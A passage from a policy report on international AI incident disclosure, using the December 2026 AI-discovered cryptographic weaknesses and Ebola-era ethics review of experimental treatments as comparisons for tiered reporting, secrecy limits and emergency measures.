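A recipient who wants to share more widely asks the sender first. The protocol has no legal force, and it works because people who break confidences stop receiving them. That may not be enough between governments, because a court or a public records law can force an official to release a document whatever its colour label. A treaty would have to give the labels legal protection.

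### A sketch of duties and access

The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cybersecurity in essential services, already staggers incident reports. An organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. The table sketches how this schedule could apply to AI incidents. No government has adopted or tested this version.

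| Stage | All states (roughly green) | Affected states (amber) | Vetted investigators (red) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First notice, as soon as someone reasonably suspects a serious incident | Nothing, unless the harm is likely to spread to them | What seems to have happened, which system, what to switch off, whom to call | The same, with confirmation that the developer is preserving its logs |
| 24 hours | System and version, level of confidence, protective steps | Known local victims, signs to search for | Raw log extracts |
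| 72 hours | Signs that are safe to circulate, number of countries affected | Logs concerning their own territory, first test results | Full test results, supervised access to the model |
| Final report, within 60 days of the end, with updates every four weeks | Cause, harm and remedies, without secrets | Remaining risks to their own systems | The unredacted report; access to weights in exceptional cases |

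The first two stages deliberately include little more than the nuclear convention's opening notice, so that engineers can concentrate on containing the incident. A country shouldn't have to apply for the middle level, because it may not know that it is affected. The developer would give each government the list of victims on its own territory, but not the lists for other places.

Investigators could come from the national AI institutes. They would need security clearance, couldn't have a financial interest in a rival of the developer under investigation, and couldn't work for a rival for a set period afterwards. The developer could object to a particular investigator and give reasons, but it couldn't refuse an investigation.

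### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

The first large test of who gets told about a hazard involved one that AI had found and that had harmed nobody. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always been there. None of the main laws on AI incidents would clearly have required a report.

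The companies told the US government first. They say they did so promptly and then consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) traces the private talks back to the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the American AI institute and the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks and protects codes, that their progress on the relevant mathematics was much faster than expected. The dates when they reported the specific weaknesses aren't public.

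Everyone else began to find out on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use" (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA called the discoveries a "significant threat" to encryption (Reuters, *US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, 2026) and urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These newer methods are meant to withstand quantum computers and don't share the newly discovered weaknesses.

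Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said on 3 December that the centre had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He confirmed that it was new and valid, and told the public not to worry about their bank accounts. He wouldn't name the algorithms or say whether an attack would need a quantum computer.

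Officials in the European Union had much less information. Zerkalo.az's *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, describes them trying to assess the risk and calm the public without enough reliable information. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer, doubted that outsiders would ever see the details and expected Europe to keep getting vital information late. *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus* (Clark and Roussi, 2026) reports that European officials and researchers also feared having to depend on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of Europe's security. Part of the problem lies within the EU, whose auditors had in September criticised gaps in information sharing that hinder its response to major cyber incidents (Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing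 Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*).

### Which secrets were worth keeping

Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact timing of the discoveries. The case for withholding the methods is very strong, because anyone who learned them now could use them against systems that still rely on the old cryptography. A company can often patch a software fault within weeks, but replacing cryptography takes years. American agencies have until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for their most important systems. Even Anthropic and OpenAI, which are hurrying, expect to need until the first half of 2027.

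Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) shows that the company made a different choice in July, when the danger was smaller. It published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened form of the common cipher AES, because neither affected any system in use. In November, it showed outside cryptographers and the government its theoretical work on lattices, a family of mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods, before publishing the results. It seems sensible to keep more secret when more live systems are at risk.

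Whether to withhold the algorithms' names is harder to judge. If a rival considered ten algorithms equally promising targets, naming the weak one would save it nine tenths of the search. But a foreign government that doesn't know the name can't tell which of its own systems to replace first. The NSA partly solved this problem by publishing a list of methods to remove, without saying whether any had been broken.

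A general warning would have revealed far less, and delaying one can do harm. The NSA believes that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. A foreign ministry warned in the summer could have moved its diplomatic traffic to safer methods. Without that warning, anything it sent by the old methods in the meantime may one day be readable.

Some of the information withheld would not have helped an attacker. Anthropic had published its lattice papers two days before the NSA's warning, and many people couldn't tell whether the two were connected. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was and that cryptocurrencies fell sharply. The British official said on 3 December that the papers and the warning were separate matters, and the companies said the same on 5 December.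 The NSA could have said so in one sentence of its original warning.

The exact dates of the discoveries may be sensitive too, because they might help a rival estimate how much work the discoveries took. But without the dates, outsiders can't check whether the companies reported promptly. A vetted investigator could confirm the dates and publish only whether the report met the deadline.

A government can sometimes check the discovery without learning the method. In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green explains that a complete attack is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can see whether it recovers keys and forges signatures. A government could create a new key, ask the company to forge a signature for it and check the result in moments. Partial attacks, which only reduce the work needed, are much harder to check. A computer-checked proof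 helps, but Green notes that experts often still have to check that the theorem is stated correctly, which would show them at least part of the method.

VandeHei reports that the companies hadn't cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, so a full demonstration might not have been possible. The best substitute would probably be a small group of cryptographers with security clearances, drawn from several countries, who could read the work and tell their governments how urgent it was.

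The December case also shows a flaw in the sketch above. Almost every country uses the affected cryptography, so "affected states" would mean nearly all of them, and details shared with more than 190 governments wouldn't stay secret. For a hazard this widespread, all states should get a general warning and only investigators should get full details, with no intermediate level of disclosure.

### National security

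A government that hears first can use national security to justify almost any delay. It may also want to exploit a weakness before anyone repairs it. There is no public evidence that the United States did so here, and VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies expected. He also reports that the Trump administration asked them to pause the research. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials feared China would steal the research. The NSA has since disputed reports that it requested a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Foreign governments cannot settle that dispute, so they have a fair reason to want a source other than the NSA.

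The remedy would be to limit what a government can withhold, and for how long. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, the national team that receives a report of a fault in software or a connected device can delay passing it to other member states on cybersecurity grounds, but only for as long as strictly necessary. An AI treaty could let a government keep a method secret indefinitely but make any decision to withhold the warning itself expire after perhaps 30 days. To renew it, the government would have to persuade staff with security clearance at the body responsible for declarations.

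The United States might well refuse even that. It could take the smaller step of briefing more allies when it briefs the United Kingdom. That would have addressed much of the European complaint.

### Trade secrets and private conversations

Developers reasonably fear losing trade secrets, because a full log can show a competitor how an agent's software works, and some governments would be tempted to pass it to a favored domestic company. Redaction deals with most of this risk if someone checks what was removed. California already lets developers redact the safety documents they must publish, provided they describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years. An incident regime could adopt the same rule and let a vetted investigator compare the redacted and full versions.

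Redaction works less well for users' conversations. Removing someone's name from a long exchange about a rare illness in a small town may not hide who they are. Where possible, the developer should keep the data and let others send it queries, an approach African governments have proposed for pathogen sequences. A health ministry worried about a chatbot update could ask how many users in its country had shown signs of crisis each week. The developer would return the weekly totals and withhold any below, say, ten.

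This method relies on the developer to count honestly, so investigators would need to read a random sample of the conversations, bound by the same kind of confidentiality as doctors. This would intrude on some people's privacy, but a few hundred conversations would usually be enough to show whether the totals were credible.

### Reports as evidence against the reporter

A developer that describes its own failure within 24 hours may be producing evidence for a lawsuit against it. Companies have less legal protection than people do in this situation. American courts don't recognise a corporate right against self-incrimination, and EU regulators can demand a company's documents, though they can't force it to admit an offence. Individual engineers do have such rights, and may stop talking to investigators on a lawyer's advice.

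Aviation has the best-known model for investigating accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, accident investigations exist solely to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and police conduct separate inquiries. Investigators' records, such as witness statements and cockpit recordings, are protected from disclosure unless a competent authority decides that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the harm. The country where the crash happened normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline, designer and manufacturer can send representatives. AI investigations could work the same way, with the harmed country in charge and the developer's country taking part.

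However, a developer can often hide an AI incident in a way that an airline can't hide a crash. The closer comparison is the American system for reporting mistakes and near misses in aviation. Pilots and air traffic controllers send their reports to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, and treats whether reports should go to a regulator or another agency as one of the main design questions. The aviation example suggests that reports of near misses and minor incidents should go to an agency that can't punish anyone.

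Developers couldn't report serious AI incidents anonymously, because governments need to know which system to switch off. But an AI treaty could prevent authorities from using a developer's prompt and honest report to fine it, unless the developer consents to that use. German data protection law already gives this protection to companies that report their own data breaches. Victims could still sue, and prosecutors could still bring a case, using evidence they obtained elsewhere. A developer that reported late or falsified its logs would lose the protection.

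The protection would let some companies escape penalties they deserve, because the best evidence against them would be in their own reports. That is probably worth accepting while so few incidents come to light, but regulators should review the protection once they have a better idea of how many incidents they are missing.

### What other countries should get in return

Countries that build no frontier models still have evidence to contribute. Their hospitals treat people harmed by chatbots, and their servers hold logs of what an AI agent did after it broke in. If they share this evidence and hear nothing back, they will be in much the same position as Guinea, whose Ebola virus sequence helped an American company develop a drug.

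Affected countries should be entitled first to an explanation of what happened to them, including any findings based on their evidence. They should also get the remedy at the same time as the developer's home country. This is easier to promise for AI than for epidemics, because a software patch costs almost nothing to copy, while governments compete for a limited supply of vaccine.

Skilled people and modern equipment are still scarce. About 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption, according to Whitehouse, and people with up-to-date devices will receive the remaining protection automatically. A country that relies on old phones and unsupported servers would benefit much less from the same advice. Developers that sell services in such countries could reserve part of their emergency staff and computing power for them, much as the African pathogen proposal reserves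 a share of medical products.

Royalties on models would be harder to justify as part of an emergency regime, since incident evidence adds little to a model's commercial value. Governments should settle separately whether companies must pay for the texts and conversations they use to train models, because that much larger question could delay an agreement for years.

Countries should agree before an incident on what they will receive in return for what they share, and they should not make the first warning conditional on it. A government that withheld news of a dangerous AI agent until it had a better offer would endanger its neighbours, which may also have no AI companies.

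## How untested treatments were reviewed during Ebola epidemics

When WHO declared the West African Ebola epidemic an emergency in August 2014, there was no proven drug or vaccine, though a few candidates had worked in monkeys. Doctors had to decide whether to give them to people, who should get them first, and how to find out whether they helped. An ethics panel answered the first question in a three-hour conference call, but researchers needed another five years to show which drugs saved lives.

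### Ordinary review, and why epidemics strain it

Researchers who want to test a drug on people normally send a detailed plan, called a protocol, to an independent ethics committee. The committee checks whether the study can answer its question, whether the likely benefits justify the risks, and whether participants are chosen fairly and will understand what they are agreeing to. It can demand changes or refuse approval. *Ethics review of studies during public health emergencies* (Alirol, Kuesel and colleagues, 2017) describes the committee that reviews WHO's own research. That committee has 27 members, including clinical researchers, lawyers, social scientists and a lay person, and normally meets once a month.

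Reported cases in West Africa were doubling about every four weeks on average, so a research team that just missed a review committee's monthly meeting might have twice as many patients by the next one. The facts that committees rely on also kept changing. To judge the risk of a new drug, members need to know how dangerous the disease is without it, but Ebola's death rate ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the patient's age and country.

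Consent was also harder to obtain. Patients in treatment centres were extremely sick and isolated, and the staff explaining a trial wore protective suits and had little time. Many patients probably saw the trial as their only chance of survival, so it is doubtful that they felt free to refuse. Many studies also started late. *Research Ethics Committees (RECs) and epidemic response* attributes the delays to weak coordination between countries and institutions, and to inexperience with urgent reviews among committees in the affected countries.

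### Who got the first doses of ZMapp

Sheik Humarr Khan was leading Sierra Leone's fight against Ebola when he caught the disease in late July 2014. Doctors at an MSF treatment unit debated whether to give him ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies that nobody had tried in a human. *Sierra Leone 'hero' doctor's death exposes slow Ebola response* (Fofana and Flynn, 2014) reports that staff agonised over favouring one patient above hundreds of others and the risk of a popular backlash.

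The doctors decided against giving Khan the experimental drug. MSF later explained that he was already producing antibodies, which suggested he might recover, and that he was due to move to a European hospital better able to handle complications. The Christian Science Monitor's *Doctors defend decision to not give experimental Ebola drug* reports that the doctors never told him the drug existed, because they thought it would be unethical to mention a treatment they might not use. His condition then worsened, the evacuation company refused to move him, and he died on 29 July.

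The experimental drug ZMapp went to two American aid workers, who recovered, and to a Spanish priest, who died. The manufacturer had run out of it by mid-August 2014, according to The Scientist. The apparent preference for foreigners "provoked a firestorm" (*Ethical Allocation of Drugs and Vaccines in the West African Ebola Epidemic*). In *Experimental medicine in a time of Ebola*, Piot, Heymann and Farrar (2014) called for African patients to have access to experimental drugs as well.

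Some people defended giving health workers priority. *Ebola, epidemics, and ethics* argues that society has a duty to people who knowingly risk their lives for others, and that keeping them alive helps everyone else. Health workers may also be the patients best able to understand what an experimental drug involves. The bioethicists Ezekiel Emanuel and Annette Rid disagreed. They wrote in The Lancet that "well-off and well-connected patients should not be further privileged", and they included health professionals in that group (Medical Xpress' *Ethical experts urge 'fair' sharing of Ebola test drugs as doctors cured* (2014)).

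The case for giving health workers priority seems strong, but it can't justify how the doses were distributed, because it applied at least as well to Khan. His doctors' decision not to give him ZMapp was medically defensible, since they didn't know whether it would help him or kill him. Their failure to tell him about the drug is much harder to defend, because he was a specialist in diseases like Ebola and could have weighed the risk better than almost any other patient.

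### The panel of August 2014

WHO convened 12 advisers by telephone on 11 August, three days after it declared the emergency. They included experts in bioethics, Ebola care, patient safety and drug regulation. According to WHO's *Ethical considerations for use of unregistered interventions for Ebola viral disease* (2014), they agreed unanimously that doctors could offer treatments and vaccines that had never been tested in people, subject to conditions. The main ones were:

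- The product had to have proved safe and effective in relevant animals, particularly monkeys or other primates.
- The patient had to make the final choice. If the patient was too ill to do so, doctors should seek consent from the family or community.
- The treatment centre had to be able to provide normal supportive care and to monitor and manage side effects.
- Doctors had to collect useful data and share it quickly, even when they gave the product outside a trial.
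- Experimental treatment could not divert staff or money from basic outbreak control, or delay proper trials.

The panel couldn't agree on who should come first. Many members favoured health workers, along with burial teams, cleaners and relatives who nursed patients. Others thought patients in the wider community deserved the same priority, particularly for treatment.

The panel's advice also contained a tension that became important later. In the report's summary, the panel called the use of untested products "acceptable", but in the discussion it described an "ethical imperative" to offer them. It also said that researchers had a moral duty to evaluate these products in the best studies the circumstances allowed. If doctors must offer a drug to everyone they can, a trial in which half the patients don't get it is hard to justify. The panel left open how to gather data ethically while giving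 the best possible care.

### Monitored emergency use

In October 2014 a WHO working group named this kind of treatment "monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions" (MEURI). WHO included MEURI in its 2016 guidance on ethics in outbreaks and revised it in 2022. The older term, "compassionate use", had no agreed meaning, and in some countries doctors giving treatments under it didn't have to monitor patients or report results.

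*Emergency use of unproven clinical interventions outside clinical trials* (Mastroleo, Upshur and colleagues, 2022) sets out the revised version, which has twelve criteria. An authority must have declared an emergency, there must be no satisfactory proven treatment, and it must be impossible to start research immediately. A scientific committee must find enough evidence, at least from laboratory or animal studies, that the benefits probably outweigh the risks. A qualified ethics committee and the national regulator must both approve. The remaining criteria cover matters such as consent, community involvement, fair access, data collection and a plan for moving patients into research or regular care. Mastroleo and colleagues describe emergency use as a bridge to research and forbid using it as a pretext for avoiding a trial.

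The Democratic Republic of the Congo used the 2016 version during a 2018 outbreak in the west of the country. According to *Public health round-up* (2018), an ethics committee approved five unproven treatments on 4 June: ZMapp, remdesivir, favipiravir, the single antibody mAb114, and the antibody mixture that Regeneron had developed from a Guinean patient's viral genome. Clinicians decided which, if any, to give each patient. They had to obtain informed consent and report any adverse events.

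During the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors' use of unproven treatments spread rapidly in ordinary medical practice, often without meeting WHO's criteria. Mastroleo and colleagues point out that once a treatment is widely used, completing a proper evaluation becomes difficult or even impossible, partly because patients can get the treatment without joining a trial.

Schaefer (2024) makes a more basic objection, arguing that monitored emergency use, which WHO designed as a middle ground between treatment and research, is really research. He has a point about its purpose, but monitoring alone is rather poor research. If doctors give the most promising drug to the sickest patients, the drug will look worse than it is because those patients are more likely to die.

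### The argument over randomised trials

In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance, so any large difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. Emanuel and Rid wanted doctors to give experimental Ebola drugs only in such trials, according to Medical Xpress (2014). Many doctors thought it would be wrong to withhold the only available drug from people with a disease that killed most people who caught it.

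Opponents of randomisation also had practical arguments. There might be too little of a drug for a conventional trial. Many people already distrusted the foreign responders, and a rumour that doctors were drawing lots for patients' lives could have kept the sick at home. A single-arm study, in which everyone gets the drug and researchers compare the results with those of earlier patients, can start quickly and should reveal any dramatic effect. *Nubia's mother* notes that MSF took no part in the randomised ZMapp trial that followed.

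Supporters of randomisation replied that when a drug is scarce, most patients will go without it whether or not there is a trial. Drawing lots therefore doesn't reduce the number of patients treated, and it is fairer than leaving the choice to doctors or to influential friends. The drug might also be harmful. Comparisons with earlier patients are unreliable when care is improving. Suppose that better use of fluids cuts a treatment centre's death rate from 60% to 45% in the same month that it introduces a useless drug. In a single-arm study, where every patient gets the drug, it would appear to have saved 15 patients in every 100.

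WHO's ethics committee accepted the non-randomised designs it reviewed, judging that they could produce valid knowledge without withholding a drug from people who might benefit. Four studies with different designs now make it possible to check that judgement.

| Study | Design | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favipiravir (JIKI), Guinea, 2014–15 | Everyone got the drug; comparison with earlier patients | 99 adults and adolescents analysed | 20% died among those with less virus in their blood and 91% among those with the most, against benchmarks of 30% and 85% |
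| ZMapp (PREVAIL II), West Africa and the United States, 2015 | Standard care with or without ZMapp, at random | 72 patients, 71 of them evaluated | 8 of 36 died with ZMapp, 13 of 35 without |
| Ring vaccination (Ebola ça Suffit), Guinea, 2015 | Immediate or delayed vaccination, at random | 98 randomised rings, about 9,100 people | No cases after ten days among those vaccinated at once, 16 in the delayed rings |
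| Four drugs (PALM), Congo, 2018–19 | One of four drugs, at random | 681 patients | 34% died with Regeneron's mixture, 35% with mAb114, 50% with ZMapp, 53% with remdesivir |

### What the trials found

The favipiravir study couldn't settle whether the drug worked. Of the 55 patients with less virus in their blood, 11 died, compared with the 16 or 17 expected from the benchmark. Chance or better nursing could explain the difference. The study did make it unlikely that favipiravir alone could save patients with very high levels of virus. But the drug was still on the Congo's list of unproven treatments in June 2018, more than three years after the last patient enrolled in Guinea.

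The ZMapp trial had the better design but started too late. It enrolled its first patient in March 2015, when the epidemic was already shrinking, and reached only 72 of a planned 200. Fewer patients died with ZMapp, and the researchers calculated a 91.2% probability that it was better than standard care alone. They had set the bar at 97.5%. A standard formula shows how far short the trial fell. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between death rates p₁ and p₂, at the usual level of statistical significance, each group needs about

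7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients. With death rates of 37% and 22%, as in this trial, the formula gives about 141 per group, or nearly four times as many patients as enrolled.

The vaccine trial in Guinea avoided much of the ethical dispute. Whenever someone fell ill with Ebola, researchers listed that person's contacts and the contacts' own contacts as a "ring". They randomly assigned each ring to be vaccinated immediately or after 21 days. Nobody in a delayed ring was known to be infected, so the delay didn't deny treatment to a dying patient, and everyone eligible would eventually get the vaccine. In July 2015, after early results strongly favoured the vaccine, the researchers stopped delaying vaccination.

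The ring vaccination trial put the vaccine's effectiveness at 100%, with a confidence interval extending down to 69%. This estimate is somewhat biased in the vaccine's favour, because the main analysis compared people who had agreed to vaccination with everyone eligible in the rings where vaccination was delayed. A comparison of everyone eligible in both groups found a smaller and less certain effect. Even so, the trial gave doctors much better evidence than they had for any treatment. The vaccine was later licensed as Ervebo.

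The Congolese drug trial began in November 2018, during the epidemic in North Kivu and Ituri. Until then, doctors there had given the drugs under the emergency use rules, so emergency use led to a trial, as WHO had intended. Every patient in the trial received one of four candidate drugs, which removed the strongest objection to randomising. In August 2019 an interim analysis showed that two of the drugs were clearly better, and the researchers stopped giving the other two, ZMapp and remdesivir. They never compared any of the drugs with standard care alone, so it remains uncertain whether ZMapp or remdesivir helps.

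A conscientious doctor choosing from the emergency list in June 2018 could well have picked ZMapp, the only one of the five drugs with encouraging results from a randomised trial. In the later trial, about 15 more of every 100 patients died with ZMapp than with mAb114. This difference would have been hard to detect by carefully monitoring patients on different drugs, because doctors would have chosen which drug each patient got.

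The two trials also show that comparisons with earlier patients can be badly misleading. Of the patients given ZMapp, 22% died in the first trial and 50% in the second. If researchers had tested Regeneron's mixture in the Congo without a control group and compared its 34% death rate with the 37% for untreated patients in West Africa, they might have dismissed one of the two best drugs as nearly useless. Such a study would have worked for a near-perfect cure, but about a third of patients died even when given the best of these drugs.

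Opponents of randomisation were right that a group with no experimental treatment was hard to defend at the height of the epidemic. This did not rule out randomisation, because researchers can randomly assign people to one of two candidate treatments, or to earlier or later vaccination. The drug trial's other advantage was that it had enough patients.

### How fast review was

WHO's ethics committee reviewed 24 new Ebola protocols and 22 amendments between August 2014 and April 2016. It briefed all its members beforehand on the likely drugs and vaccines, and set up a subcommittee of volunteers to read submissions at short notice. Members started reading before all the documents had arrived. The table gives the average times, in working days, that Alirol and colleagues report for new studies.

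| Stage | Full committee | Expedited, by two members | All reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete submission to first decision | 6.8 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| First decision to reply | 6.8 | 7.2 | 6.9 |
| Reply to final approval | 6.5 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Whole process | 18.8 | 14 | 15 |
| Longest case | 32 | 26 | 32 |

(The stages add up to more than the totals, presumably because some studies didn't need every stage.) Expedited review was for minor changes, additional sites and studies with minimal risk, so the first column applies to a trial of a new drug. It shows nearly four weeks from submission to approval. For about a third of that time, the committee was waiting for a reply to its questions.

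Most of the faults that delayed approval were unrelated to Ebola. Protocols contradicted themselves or left out basic information, such as the sample size or the reason for choosing a dose. Teams testing the same vaccine used different standards for recording side effects. Consent documents were full of scientific and legal jargon. At least eight of the 24 protocols were unclear about the role of local researchers, and many didn't specify who would own patients' samples. A colleague with a checklist could have caught many of these faults before submission.

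The committee's most serious objection was to the exclusion of pregnant women and young children. About 90% of pregnant women with Ebola had died in earlier outbreaks, so researchers were excluding some of the people with the most to gain. The committee systematically asked researchers to include them unless there was evidence that treatment was riskier for them than ordinary care. When researchers neither changed the protocol nor supplied the evidence, the committee let the studies go ahead rather than delay them for everyone. *Nubia's mother* describes a Guinean woman, seven months pregnant, whose household contact had died of Ebola. She couldn't have the vaccine because of her pregnancy, and then tested positive herself.

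These review times are for one committee, and most trials needed approval from several. A vaccine trial in Sierra Leone had to satisfy a London ethics committee, the Sierra Leonean ethics committee and the national drug regulator, according to *EBOVAC-Salone*. The two Sierra Leonean bodies received far more submissions than usual but still finished most reviews within a month. Reviews could run at the same time, but their conclusions sometimes conflicted, and changes made for one committee might then need approval from the others.

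Review can explain only part of the delay in starting trials. The first patient in a favipiravir trial enrolled 131 days after WHO declared the emergency, and the vaccine trial in Guinea began after 227 days. In that time, researchers also had to establish a safe dose, obtain supplies, train staff and agree on a trial design.

### Four days in Uganda, five months in the Congo

In 2022, Uganda had an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the Ebola virus for which no licensed vaccine existed. Candidate vaccine doses arrived 79 days after the government declared the outbreak. By then, there were no new patients whose contacts could join a trial. Researchers kept the trial protocol ready and stored doses in Kampala. The government declared another Sudan virus outbreak on 30 January 2025, and the first trial participants received the vaccine four days later.

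The Congo had no such head start in 2026. The table compares the three outbreaks.

| | Uganda, 2022 | Uganda, 2025 | Congo, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus | Sudan | Sudan | Bundibugyo |
| Outbreak declared | 20 September | 30 January | 15 May |
| Vaccine available at that point | Candidates, but no doses in the country | Candidate doses in Kampala | Only Ervebo, licensed for a different virus |
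| First vaccination in an efficacy trial | None during the outbreak | 3 February | Late October |
| Wait | Not applicable | 4 days | More than five months |

The Congolese trial, Tumaini, vaccinated its first participant in Bunia, the capital of Ituri. It can test several vaccines, offering them to the contacts of confirmed patients. It began with Ervebo, which might offer some protection against Bundibugyo. By 21 October the Congo had confirmed 9,552 cases and 4,602 deaths, according to Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026).

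Vaccines designed against the Bundibugyo virus were delayed almost entirely because none was ready. Scientists identified the virus in 2007, but it had caused only two outbreaks before this one, and researchers gave priority to the more common Ebola virus (Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026)). Gavi's *The world's first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials* (2026) reported on 23 July that the first human trial had started. In early November, WHO's advisers recommended the University of Oxford's vaccine for Tumaini on the basis of animal and early human data. The first participants received it on 30 November, after the Congolese regulator had approved it. The time from recommendation to first vaccination was less than four weeks of the 28-week total, and some of it presumably went on shipping and training.

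Ervebo needs a different explanation, because it had been on the market for years. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) shows that Tumaini was still waiting for ethical and regulatory approval on 13 October, about ten days before it began. CEPI didn't say when the reviewers received the protocol, so the length of the review is unclear. If it took as long as the slowest review by WHO's committee in 2014–16, it lasted a little over six weeks. That would leave about 16 weeks for deciding whether Ervebo was worth testing, designing the trial, and finding the money and staff.

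Much of that work could have been done before May. It was already clear that Ervebo was the only licensed vaccine that might be tried against a Bundibugyo epidemic. There were fair reasons to hesitate, since a vaccine that didn't work could have given people false confidence and used up doses needed elsewhere. But experts could have debated those reasons, and an ethics committee could have reviewed a draft protocol, in any of the preceding years. It is still unknown whether Ervebo protects against Bundibugyo, so nobody can say how many cases an earlier start would have prevented.

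The Ugandan trial started almost at once, but the outbreak ended in April 2025 with 12 confirmed cases, too few to show whether the vaccine worked. If trials used the same protocol from one outbreak to the next, researchers could combine the results from several small outbreaks.

### What made review quick and worth having

The faster reviews all saved time without asking fewer questions. Alirol and colleagues' committee examined Ebola studies with the same considerations as any others, but it prepared its members and didn't wait for the monthly meeting. Uganda went further and did most of the work between outbreaks. Tumaini's design saves time in a similar way during an epidemic, because reviewers who have approved the main protocol only have to consider what each new vaccine changes. Even with advance approval, a committee still has to check that the plan suits the outbreak, for instance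 that the treatment centres have enough staff to run a trial without neglecting other patients.

Reviewers could also save time by working together. During the West African epidemic, an African regulators' forum organised joint reviews with help from WHO and regulators elsewhere. Alirol and colleagues propose a joint ethics committee with members from every country and institution involved in a trial. They acknowledge that it might face legal obstacles, and earlier attempts to consolidate reviews mostly failed. The committee would probably be easier to set up between epidemics, when no country has to give up control over decisions about its own dying patients.

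A quick review is worth having only if it changes what happens to patients or what doctors learn. Simplifying consent forms meets that standard, as does requiring doctors who give an untested drug to record the results and move to a trial as soon as they can. In the Congo, moving to a trial let researchers identify two effective drugs within nine months. Singh (2015), in *Humanitarian Access to Unapproved Interventions in Public Health Emergencies of International Concern*, makes the humanitarian case for early access when people face death and have no alternative, but also insists on robust monitoring. Giving early access interferes with gathering good evidence less than the debate in 2014 suggested, provided that a comparative trial follows quickly.

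Quick review was weakest in dealing with the exclusion of pregnant women from trials. The committee knew the exclusion was unjust but accepted it because it had no time to argue. Its fast-track subcommittee also had no lay member, who might have been more willing to object. Alirol and colleagues recommend a worldwide consultation on when trials should include pregnant women and children, covering the legal liability that may explain their exclusion. Researchers, regulators and insurers would have to settle these questions before an outbreak, because a committee reviewing an urgent trial will usually accept the exclusion.

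## Ethics review of emergency measures in an AI incident

Responders to a serious AI incident may have to use measures that nobody has tried on a large scale. Doctors could ask an Ebola patient for consent before giving an untested drug. But engineers who switch off a model or delete code from 50,000 computers can't ask everyone they put at risk, many of whom won't have heard of the incident.

### Five measures and the people they put at risk

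| Measure | Who bears the risk | Can responders undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Suspending a model that hospitals or emergency services rely on | Patients and callers, including those in countries the incident hasn't reached | They can restore access quickly, but a missed diagnosis may do permanent harm |
| Changing software on other people's computers | The owners, and anyone who depends on the machines | Partly, if they kept a copy of what they changed |
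| Reading users' conversations for evidence | The users, and the people they wrote about | No, because deleting the copies doesn't make the readers forget |
| Releasing a defensive tool that nobody has tested at scale | Everyone whose system runs it | They can withdraw the tool, but may not be able to repair the damage |
| Keeping a danger from the public | People who could have protected themselves | They can end the secrecy at any time, but can't give back the lost time |

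Suspending a widely used model is technically easy. *Anthropic suspends latest AI models after US blocks access to foreigners* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew two of its most powerful models in June after the US government issued a directive on national security grounds. The effect on a hospital depends on what the staff do instead. When Israel's health ministry restricted AI tools in hospitals, doctors and AI experts told Hadar (2026), in *Israel blocks hospital AI tools*, that staff had moved to their personal devices. This created new privacy problems and did little to reduce the risk of cyberattack. A hospital also can't count on switching to a competitor. *Major AI platforms reportedly suffer widespread outages* (Geo News, 2026) describes a night in September when users worldwide couldn't reach ChatGPT, Claude or Grok.

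An untested defensive tool might be an agent that finds and repairs vulnerable servers. If the agent is faulty, thousands of servers could fail on the same day. Responders could limit this risk by first testing the agent on a few hundred volunteers' servers and counting the failures. The rules for monitored emergency use similarly require doctors to record the effects of an unproven drug.

Disclosure cannot be reversed, so officials have a reason to keep a danger secret for a short time when they are unsure, within the limits suggested above for the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026.

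### What the Menlo Report adds

Computer scientists who study criminal networks have faced similar problems for years. *The Menlo Report* (Kenneally and Dittrich, 2012), which the US Department of Homeland Security funded, gives them four ethical principles. Three come from the Belmont Report of 1979, the founding American statement on research with human subjects. Researchers should respect people's right to decide for themselves, weigh benefits against harms, and share burdens and benefits fairly. *The Menlo Report* adds respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for results.

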